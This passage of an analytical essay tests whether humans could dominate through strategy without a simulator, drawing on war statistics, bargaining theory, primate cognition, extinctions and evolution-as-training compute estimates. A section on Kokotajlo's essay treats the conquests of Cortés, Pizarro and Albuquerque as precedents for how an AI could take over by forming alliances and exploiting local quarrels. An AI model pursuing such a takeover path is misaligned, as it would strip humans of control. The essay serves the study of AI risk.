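Initiators did worst in the largest wars. Lebow identifies nine such wars that drew in most of the great powers, from Louis XIV's attack on the Dutch in 1672 to the Second World War. The initiators lost eight of them, usually because they had expected a short war against a weak neighbour, but other powers came to its aid. The exception was Prussia, which seized Silesia from Austria in the 1740s.

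Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, used a different list of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, whether or not a great power took part. The states that started these wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 and only a third after 1945. They also report an earlier count by Wang and Ray, who looked only at great-power wars and found no such drop.

| Who counted | Wars | Initiators who won |
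|---|---|---|
| Lebow | 94 wars involving great or rising powers, 1648–2003 | About half |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 79 large interstate wars, 1815–1991 | 55% |
| The same | 47 of these, since 1900 | 43% |
| The same | 23 of these, since 1945 | 33% |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars, 19th century | 74% |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars, 20th century | 67% |

The figure for the period since 1945 is based on about eight victories, so recoding two or three wars would change it noticeably. More wars also now end in a draw, which lowers the share that initiators win even though they did not lose those wars.

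Some governments choose their wars better than others. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won about 80% of their wars. They won 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for other governments. This is partly because elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Reiter and Stam also think that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. In an earlier article, *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, they noted that better fighting should help democracies in every war, whereas careful selection should help only in wars they start. Democracies that were attacked did win more often than other targets, but the effect was weaker than for initiators.

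If Reiter and Stam are right, outcomes are predictable enough for careful leaders to avoid most losing wars, and many of the failures elsewhere come from carelessness. The political scientist Alexander Downes disputed the result in 2009. He found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant once he included draws and separated states that started a war from those that joined one later. Democracies have also started few large wars, so the 93% depends on a handful of cases.

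### Why a sensible gambler can lose most of his wars

These percentages measure skill only if losing a war shows bad judgment. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why it may not.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides a and b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both do better by settling if A's share x satisfies

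p − a < x < p + b

If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, both sides would accept any share between 0.5 and 0.7. War always costs something, so such a settlement exists whenever the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, and the puzzle is why they ever fail to reach one.

Fearon's main answers are hidden information and promises that can't be trusted. Each state knows more than its rival about its own army and resolve, but has a reason to exaggerate both. And a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's bargain later, so its rival may prefer to fight now, even at poor odds.

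A hypothetical example shows how hidden information affects the loss rate. A and B dispute a territory worth 100 points, of which A holds 20. A would win a war 80% of the time if B is weak and 40% of the time if B is strong. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. To avoid war, a weak B would let A have up to 90 points, while a strong B would give up no more than 50. B can't prove it is strong by saying so, because a weak B would say the same.

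A can demand 50 points and be sure of peace. Or it can demand 90, which a weak B will accept and a strong B will refuse. If B refuses, A's best choice is to fight, because war against a strong B is worth 40 − 10 = 30 points, more than the 20 it already has. The bold demand is worth

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72

on average, so A is right to make it. But all of A's wars will then be against strong opponents, and it will lose 60% of them. Over 100 such crises, A would get its way without fighting in 70, win 12 wars and lose 18. A historian with a list of wars would see only the 30 that A fought and might conclude that its leaders were fools.

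Lindley and Schildkraut defend using loss rates by arguing that luck should favour initiators as often as defenders. In the example, however, A loses most of its wars without any bad luck, because the opponents it could have beaten gave in. A win rate is also a poor guide to absolute skill because it depends on the opponent, and even AlphaZero scores only 50% against a copy of itself.

Fearon's account shows that a high loss rate is compatible with good strategy, but Lebow thinks leaders mostly don't weigh the odds in this way. He finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of his newer set of 88 uses of force since 1945. He reports that leaders often ignored useful information available to them, and that many planned only for the opening stage. Lebow judged each case knowing how it ended, so his figure may reflect the hindsight that Betts's sceptics complain about.

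Some mistakes are visible without hindsight. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its military rulers assumed that Britain wouldn't fight to get them back. Waiting longer would have improved their odds, because Britain had publicly announced deep cuts to its surface fleet and agreed to sell one of its aircraft carriers, HMS *Invincible*, to Australia. Argentina had meant to act later in the year but brought the invasion forward during a dispute over scrap-metal workers on the island of South Georgia. *Invincible* sailed with the British force that retook the Falklands in June.

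### Overconfidence in a controlled wargame

An experiment avoids part of the hindsight problem because researchers can record what people expect before they act. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues did this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They recruited 200 people to play the leaders of two fictional countries that claimed the same newly discovered source of diamonds. Each player sat at a computer and faced an opponent they couldn't see. Players divided their money between the army and other uses, and could negotiate, do nothing or attack.

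Before starting, each player predicted where he or she would finish among the 200. The average rank had to be 100.5, but on average the players expected to do clearly better than that. Players who ranked themselves higher tended to finish lower, and they were more likely to launch an unprovoked attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

Johnson and colleagues also measured testosterone in the players' saliva. Higher testosterone was associated with higher expectations across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the researchers couldn't distinguish its effect from other differences between the sexes.

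The players were volunteers with little at stake and no staff to check their reasoning. Real leaders have advisers, though advisers may tell them what they want to hear. The experiment shows that ordinary people enter this kind of contest overconfident, and that overconfidence is correlated with aggression. It can't be used to estimate how many real wars overconfidence has caused.

Overconfidence may not even be a strategic weakness over the long run. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 paper by Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman, used a computer model of many states competing for territory. Some states judged their chances accurately, while others were too bold or too timid. The overconfident states eventually dominated, because they tried more conquests and joined in attacks on weak neighbours, while accurate states passed up fights they would probably have won. The result depends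 on the model's rules, including how large an advantage a state requires before it attacks. Even so, overconfidence may have helped real states survive, despite leading them into some wars they lost.

### Who gets to make the decisions

Human strategy might also be mediocre because the best reasoners are seldom in charge. Barak and Edelman cite moderate test scores for chief executives and politicians. These scores come from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave young men before military service. The average head of a firm with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 80% of the men tested. Members of parliament averaged about 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors averaged 1.2, higher than about 88%, yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors.

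But the same figures show scores rising with firm size, from 0.4 for the heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest group. *Match Made at Birth?*, by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, also used the Swedish tests. It found that chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors but scored about half a standard deviation higher on traits that an army psychologist rated in an interview, such as persistence and emotional stability. Dal Bó and colleagues themselves took their results as good news about Swedish democracy, because politicians scored higher than the public and higher than their own siblings.

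A modest average at the top is what we should expect if a job demands several different qualities. Suppose that fitness to run a large firm follows a bell curve and that firms pick the fittest one man in a thousand. The men they pick will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in fitness. If their average test score is 0.85, the correlation between score and fitness is

0.85 / 3.37 ≈ 0.25

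That is a weak correlation, but on these assumptions a man who scored three standard deviations above the mean would still be about eleven times as likely to get the job as a man with an average score. Real selection is less tidy, and a correlation doesn't prove that intelligence causes the success. But the example shows that intelligence can help considerably even if most people at the top are not exceptionally intelligent.

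Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues more broadly that power depends mostly on authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate with someone. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Patel reaches this view by considering two definitions of intelligence. If it means the ability to achieve one's goals in many different settings, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent in history, but few people use the word that way. If it means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world, and they don't. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading guides to power because their designers removed everything except strategic reasoning.

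Patel believes intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's test scores predict income only modestly, while a nation's average score predicts its prosperity much better. Richard Trevithick pioneered the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

Some of Patel's readers replied that a trait can matter a great deal even if other traits matter too. They asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Gaining trust also takes some strategic skill, because a politician has to work out which allies to approach and what each wants. Stalin rose partly by using a dull administrative post to place his supporters throughout the Communist Party.

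Patel's argument also weakens the rejoinder. If governments don't choose leaders for their strategic reasoning, those leaders' blunders are weak evidence about how well people can learn to reason strategically without a simulator. George Ball recognized without a simulator that the comparison of Vietnam with Korea was misleading, but the decision was President Johnson's.

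## Whether strategy or accumulated culture made humans dominant

Patel thinks that leaders owe their power mainly to other people's cooperation. Many anthropologists similarly think that humans owe most of their success against other animals to know-how inherited from earlier generations, whereas the human counterexample assumes that it came largely from better strategy. Some historians also think that the most famous conquests owed more to disease and local allies than to the conquerors' cunning.

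### Plans made on the spot

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues for strategy in *The cognitive niche*. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism that is better off keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour and poisons, and predators evolve ways around them, over many generations. Humans can find a way around a defence in an afternoon. They picture how an animal will behave, build a trap to match, and change the trap if it fails. The animal's species can respond only by evolving, which is far too slow. Pinker calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

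His main example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They smoked it with material from old termite nests, sealed the other exits and listened for movement underground. After they had dug several holes without finding anything, one man knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to mark the distance, and they reached the armadillo on the next attempt.

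The hunters planned this without a simulator, as the counterexample requires. But Pinker himself says that they had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The vine looks like improvisation, while the men probably learned as boys that termite nests make good smoke.

### Practices that work without being understood

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think inherited culture matters much more than strategy. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage it through cumulative culture, the knowledge and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

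In one thought experiment, a newcomer is stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and would freeze before inventing half of the tools and techniques the Inuit used to survive there. To eat in winter, an Inuit hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell whether the seal still used it, and feel out the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler. He then laid a bit of down over the opening and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head, a lamp that burned seal fat, and boots sewn with a waterproof double stitch.

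Sir John Franklin's British naval expedition is their best-known case. It set out in 1845 with a select crew, a large library and food for three years, and in 1846 the ice trapped its two ships at the island. The men eventually tried to walk out, and all of them died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and stayed for two winters. He asked the Netsilik to teach him their methods, including how to drive dog sleds, catch seals and sew clothes from animal skins. He later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

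The comparison is flawed partly because Franklin's expedition still had 105 men when they abandoned their ships, whereas Amundsen had six companions. Land that supported small bands of Inuit might not have fed a hundred sailors, even if they had known everything the Inuit knew. Amundsen also made a strategic decision when he chose to learn from the Netsilik, and Franklin's officers could have made the same decision.

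The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland failed to reinvent tools they had seen and needed, even though they were not newcomers to the region. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, who were by custom buried with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou or catch the plentiful fish in the streams. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

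People can also follow a good practice without knowing why it works. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish that carry toxins, but Boyd and colleagues report that the women's reasons for the taboo differ widely. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) points out that amounts too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who tried a shortcut and tasted the result would conclude that it was safe.

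### Why copying alone is not enough

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying does not make a population more capable, even though it spares imitators the effort of discovery. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 and the effort of working it out subtracts 3, so that people who learn for themselves end up with 7. The first imitators copy them and get the full 10. Imitators therefore multiply, and more and more of them copy other imitators, whose technique may be out of date because conditions have changed. Imitation keeps spreading until only 70% of imitators have a technique that still works. Imitators then also average 7, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied anyone.

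Culture helps a population only if copying also leads to better techniques. Copying can do this if people copy when the evidence is poor and think for themselves when it is clear. Copying also lets each generation start with a good bow instead of none. Small random changes to a bow improve it about half the time, unless the design is already ideal, while large changes rarely do. People can also copy the most successful hunter in the area and unknowingly pick up the one habit that matters along with several that don't.

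Accidents also help. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fixed a half-submerged board to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made even cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into a keel, which Reimer had not planned.

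The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since Pinker also gives learning from others a large role. Some individual intelligence seems necessary before culture can start. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) found that in its models, individuals who know too little produce no behaviour worth copying, so social learning never becomes established. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a review of explanations of human evolution, lists the cultural account alongside the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, which stresses alliances, manipulation and deception within groups. That hypothesis would fit the counterexample much better, because these are political skills.

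### What apes and small children can do

If humans became dominant because they were better all-round reasoners, even young children should beat apes on every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same tests. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, judging quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

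| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

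The children matched the chimpanzees on physical problems and did much better on social ones, especially learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that the rest of human thinking later develops through these skills.

Children and chimpanzees tied on causality largely because of one task, using a stick to pull in a reward. It counted for a quarter of the causality score, although each participant had only one try at it. On this task, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, against 23% of children. On the other three causal tasks, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to Pinker's account. The apes might also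 have been at a disadvantage because the experimenters were human, though earlier studies gave no sign of this.

The results separate culture from strategy less neatly than they appear to in the table. Reading another person's intentions helps a child learn from a teacher, and it would also help a general anticipate an enemy. The tests also involved toddlers, who can't plan a military campaign or a long hunt.

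Chimpanzees did better still in a direct contest. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played on touch screens. Each pressed left or right without seeing the other's choice. One player, the Matcher, won if the choices were the same, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they differed.

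The best play in such a game is to be unpredictable in the right proportions. Suppose the Matcher earns a for matching on the left and b for matching on the right, and the Mismatcher goes right with probability q. The Matcher can't exploit this if both sides are equally good for it:

(1 − q)a = qb, so q = a / (a + b)

If the Matcher's reward for matching on the left is three times the reward for matching on the right, the Mismatcher should go right 75% of the time. If it is four times as large, the Mismatcher should go right 80% of the time. The Matcher should choose each side 50% of the time in both cases. Oddly, only the player whose rewards have stayed the same should change strategy. When both players follow these strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

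In the three versions of the game, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would go right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. People in Japan and in Bossou, Guinea, played the third version. Their choices differed from the theory's predictions by 13 percentage points on average, compared with two for the chimpanzees.

Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees track an opponent's habits better than humans do, perhaps because language took over some of the brain capacity that humans once used for this. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but their play was still closer to equilibrium when the researchers compared only the first 400. They also had long experience with touch screens, and every pair was a mother and her offspring. No chimpanzee played against a human, and the closer fit doesn't prove that the chimpanzees would have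 won, because equilibrium play protects a player from exploitation but doesn't make the most of a weak opponent's mistakes.

The setting matters more to the counterexample than who won. The game had fixed rules, instant rewards and hundreds of repetitions, which makes it more like AlphaZero's training than like diplomacy. The humans also couldn't talk to each other. People may owe their success to very different contests, in which they can form a coalition and explain a plan to its members.

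### Extinct animals and Neanderthals

In *Better without AI*, former AI researcher David Chapman disputes a common argument that humans' dominance over less intelligent chimpanzees shows that intelligence brings power. He points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture and without any rise in innate intelligence.

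Chapman's date is too late. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and large animals tended to disappear soon after they arrived. In a 2006 review, Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky put the loss at 72% of the genera of large mammals in North America, 83% in South America and 88% in Australia. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about a fifth. But Chapman is right that there was a long delay. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began spreading across the world around 60,000 years ago, so four-fifths of its history had passed by then. Brains had reached roughly their modern size long before, but skulls went on changing shape, so a late change in how people thought remains possible.

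The climate was also changing when many of these animals died out, and researchers still argue over how much it contributed, especially in North America. But it can't explain the extinction of New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds that vanished within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement in the 13th century.

Even where hunters caused extinctions, they needn't have been good strategists. In John Alroy's 2001 simulation of North America, hunters killed whatever they happened to meet and put only limited effort into hunting. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 species would survive. Large animals breed slowly, so a small excess of deaths is enough to wipe them out. If hunting shrinks a herd of 10,000 by 1% a year, the last animal dies after about 900 years, but the herd shrinks by only about a quarter during a hunter's 30-year career. Nobody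 planned such an outcome, and people who depended on the herds for food had good reason to avoid it.

Neanderthals are a harder test, because they had brains as large as ours, made tools and hunted big game. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Several models explain their disappearance without the traditional assumption that modern humans were more intelligent.

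Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman published the simplest in 2017. In their model, bands of both species die out at random, and other bands take over the empty territory, with neither species having any advantage. Imagine a region with room for 100 bands, one of them newly arrived from Africa. The newcomer's descendants have a 1% chance of eventually filling the whole region by luck. But if modern humans keep arriving and no Neanderthals move the other way, the attempts add up. After 300 separate arrivals, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

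1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In a 2019 study, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 with no modern humans present. They found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could together have wiped out populations of any of these sizes within 10,000 years. William Gilpin, Feldman and Kenichi Aoki had shown in 2016 that a small group could displace a larger one of equal intelligence if it started with a richer culture.

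These models show only that a cognitive advantage wasn't necessary. Kolodny and Feldman present theirs as a baseline that other explanations must improve on, and they don't rule out that modern humans were cleverer. But the claim that Neanderthals lost to better strategists needs evidence beyond their disappearance.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

When humans fight other humans, both sides can plan, talk and learn from others, so a lopsided result may be better evidence about strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, discusses three such results in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was replying to people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

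Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

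Kokotajlo thinks technology was important but not sufficient. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He credits the difference to diplomatic and strategic cunning. The invaders judged well whom they could win over and when they could break a promise, while their opponents often misjudged them. He attributes this judgment to experience, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for generations.

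Readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés had taken the first emperor hostage before it arrived, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. This is a fair defence of the claim that cunning mattered, but it is weaker for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during disorder he had not caused.

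Local allies are a more serious difficulty. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native. He treats this as support for his view, because he sees conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle. But the city of Tlaxcala had long been at war with the Aztecs, and its leaders used the Spaniards to destroy them. The Tlaxcalans kept special privileges under Spanish rule. From their point of view, Cortés was a useful mercenary in a local war, and some of the cunning behind the conquest was their own.

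Growth through alliances also means that the size of a conquest is a poor measure of the conqueror's skill. A force of 500 men has to double seven to nine times to become an army of 80,000 to 200,000. A modest advantage or early luck could start this growth, and the army's final size would then depend mostly on how many people were available to join.

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late 18th century. His earlier article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their expansion to their success in finding local allies and, above all, to their deference to strong Asian and African states. According to the publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans came to dominate the seas largely by default, because land powers cared little about naval war and trade. A review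 of the book in New York Journal of Books adds that Pizarro had only a few cannon and basic muskets, and that most of the fighting was hand to hand.

This changes how Afonso's career looks, because he took ports but left the inland empires alone. He also failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, so he never completed his plan to control the main routes. Sharman may go too far, since by the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state and a navy that none could match. Deference can also be good strategy, since a small company of foreigners that recognised when to bow to the Mughal emperor had judged the balance of power correctly.

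Kokotajlo's examples also include only winners. When asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Narváez came from the same military culture as Cortés, but he found no rich empire with resentful subjects.

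### What remains of the counterexample

If Pinker is right, humans used strategy to defeat other animals, and it worked because the animals could change their defences only over generations. Governments can change their plans within days, so the precedent would apply to an AI only if the AI could adapt much faster than governments. Human history offers no example of one group of people having that kind of advantage over another.

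If Boyd and colleagues are right, humans became dominant as a population of fairly ordinary learners with a large stock of inherited techniques. That population had no simulator, so the counterexample still holds for populations, unless building up the stock was itself a form of training. The counterexample gives much less reason to fear a single brilliant newcomer, who might be in Franklin's position. Vinding (2020) adds in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. An AI would face opponents who already have language, science and armies. But a language model starts with much of what humans have written down, and mainly lacks the know-how that people pass on by showing each other.

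If random hunting or chance migration is enough to explain an outcome, we can't use that outcome to judge whether strategy mattered. This excludes many of the extinctions, and possibly the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

The conquests are the best remaining evidence, because the losers were as intelligent as the winners. They suggest that a small group can gain a great deal from a moderate advantage in assessing other people's quarrels, provided the quarrels already exist. But that advantage came from practice. Cortés had no simulator, but he had spent 15 years in the Caribbean before he sailed for Mexico, and had taken part in the successful conquest of Cuba, where the opponent was weaker.

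## Evolution and recorded history as a training environment

Cortés's years in the Caribbean were only the latest part of his preparation. Natural selection had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before he was born, and his society had written accounts of sieges, treaties and betrayals going back to antiquity. Some critics of the human counterexample count all of this as training. They consider it unfair to compare a supposedly untrained human with AlphaZero and its 44 million games, because most of the human's training came from the experience of other people and animals.

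The results of that practice could have reached Cortés through his genes, or through what people wrote down and taught him. Genes change slowly and carry little information. Written history grows much faster, and a language model can read it even though it inherits no genes.

### How much a genome can carry

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than clever learning. Neural networks need far more labelled examples than children do. One network learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million question-answer pairs, and a child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need about four months to hear that many answers. Zador attributes this difference to animals being born with much of what they need. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt walks within hours.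 Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador describes learning within a lifetime as an inner loop and evolution as an outer one. Natural selection works like reinforcement learning over generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. An artificial network usually starts with random connections, so its training has to replace both evolution and lifetime learning. On this account, the fair comparison for AlphaZero's games is a person's life plus the lives of all their ancestors.

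But very little can pass from the outer loop to the inner one. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which amounts to two bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A full wiring list would need

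10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a list of them would fit into 7 kilobytes.

Human genes work by controlling how cells grow and connect, so they can hold only rules for growing a brain. The genome has room for a manual of strategy, since an English translation of Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* takes up less than a tenth of a megabyte, but nobody knows how genes could encode advice about sieges.

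Genes could more easily encode a readiness to learn certain things than the knowledge itself. Zador notes that young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they live. Humans may similarly be born ready to track who is allied with whom, and then learn the alliances around them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adds that evolution probably supplied many specific training signals, which teach parts of the cortex what the animal needs to know. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he explains that the learning algorithm and the layout of the network are innate, so the cortex is not a blank slate.

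The small genome may even be an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), a follow-up to Zador's paper, found that compressing the instructions for a network's wiring favours simple patterns that the network can reuse and adapt when its environment changes. Longer genomes are possible, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long as ours.

If so, evolution gave humans a good general learner and few ready-made tactics. That fits Byrnes's idea of a fairly simple learning algorithm, but even a simple algorithm can take a very long search to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet finding one by trial and error takes around 10³⁸ attempts.

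### How much computation evolution used

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the size of evolution's search. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive. One of her methods was to treat evolution as a training run and count its computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which multiplies three rough guesses:

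10²¹ animals alive at once × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The time is roughly the billion years since the first neurons. The 10⁴ is for a nematode, a small worm, because Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over that period had a tiny nervous system. At her figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, seven billion humans would now add almost as much computation as all the worms, but there were far fewer humans for most of the past.

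Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its language model GPT-4, and one of his readers puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By these estimates, GPT-4's training took about 70 times as much computation as a person's lifetime. But if the person's training includes evolution since the first neurons, it took about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* points out that there is no one obvious way to count the computation that "trained" the brain, and Cotra used six.

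Her figure for evolution is also very uncertain. She took the size of past animal populations mainly from a 2009 blog post, assumed it had stayed constant for a billion years, and spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others. Cotra regarded 10⁴¹ as an upper bound on what an AI would need, because engineers can aim directly at intelligence, while natural selection rewards offspring. Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from a total for the other.

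Sempere has the opposite worry, that the figure is too low because it covers only the animals' neurons. Anyone who replayed evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. One reader of Sempere's essay replied that very simple games might be enough if the AI played them for an enormously long time. Sempere's worry is another form of the simulator objection. Natural selection took place in the real world, but engineers who wanted to repeat it quickly would have to simulate that world, and nobody knows how accurate the simulation would need to be.

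However large evolution's search was, little of it can have involved states, which first appeared only about 5,000 years ago, or 200 generations. Suppose that 1% of people at that time carried a gene variant that made them better at politics, and that carriers had 1% more surviving children than other people in every generation. Only about 7% of people would carry it today. Most such variants die out by chance before becoming that common. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new variant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading.

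Stronger selection works faster, as it did for the ability to digest milk in adulthood. People also formed coalitions and fought their neighbours long before there were states, so Cortés may well have inherited a general talent for politics. But anything he knew about dealing with an empire came from experience and from other people.

### Learning from other people's wars

In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius wrote that people can learn from their own misfortunes or, less painfully, from those of others. His example was the Roman general Regulus, who invaded North Africa in 256 BC, won a victory, and offered Carthage such harsh terms that it fought on. The next year, after a Spartan mercenary had retrained their troops, the Carthaginians destroyed Regulus's army and captured him. A general who reads Polybius can learn the danger of humiliating a beaten enemy without suffering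 a similar defeat.

Even Napoleon had years of military schooling, although he looks like an untrained genius next to AlphaZero. No commander fights in enough wars to learn everything from his own, and Napoleon advised officers to read and reread the campaigns of seven great commanders, beginning with Alexander and Hannibal.

Useful practices can also spread without anyone understanding them, if states that lack them disappear. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The survivors tended to have regular taxes and standing armies, whether or not their rulers understood why these mattered.

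However, survival alone provides very little information to learn from. There are about 2¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 25 survivors from 500 units, so a list of the survivors contains at most 140 bits, about as much as 18 typed characters. Some of the units that did not survive disappeared through a royal marriage or an inheritance, which had little to do with how well they fought.

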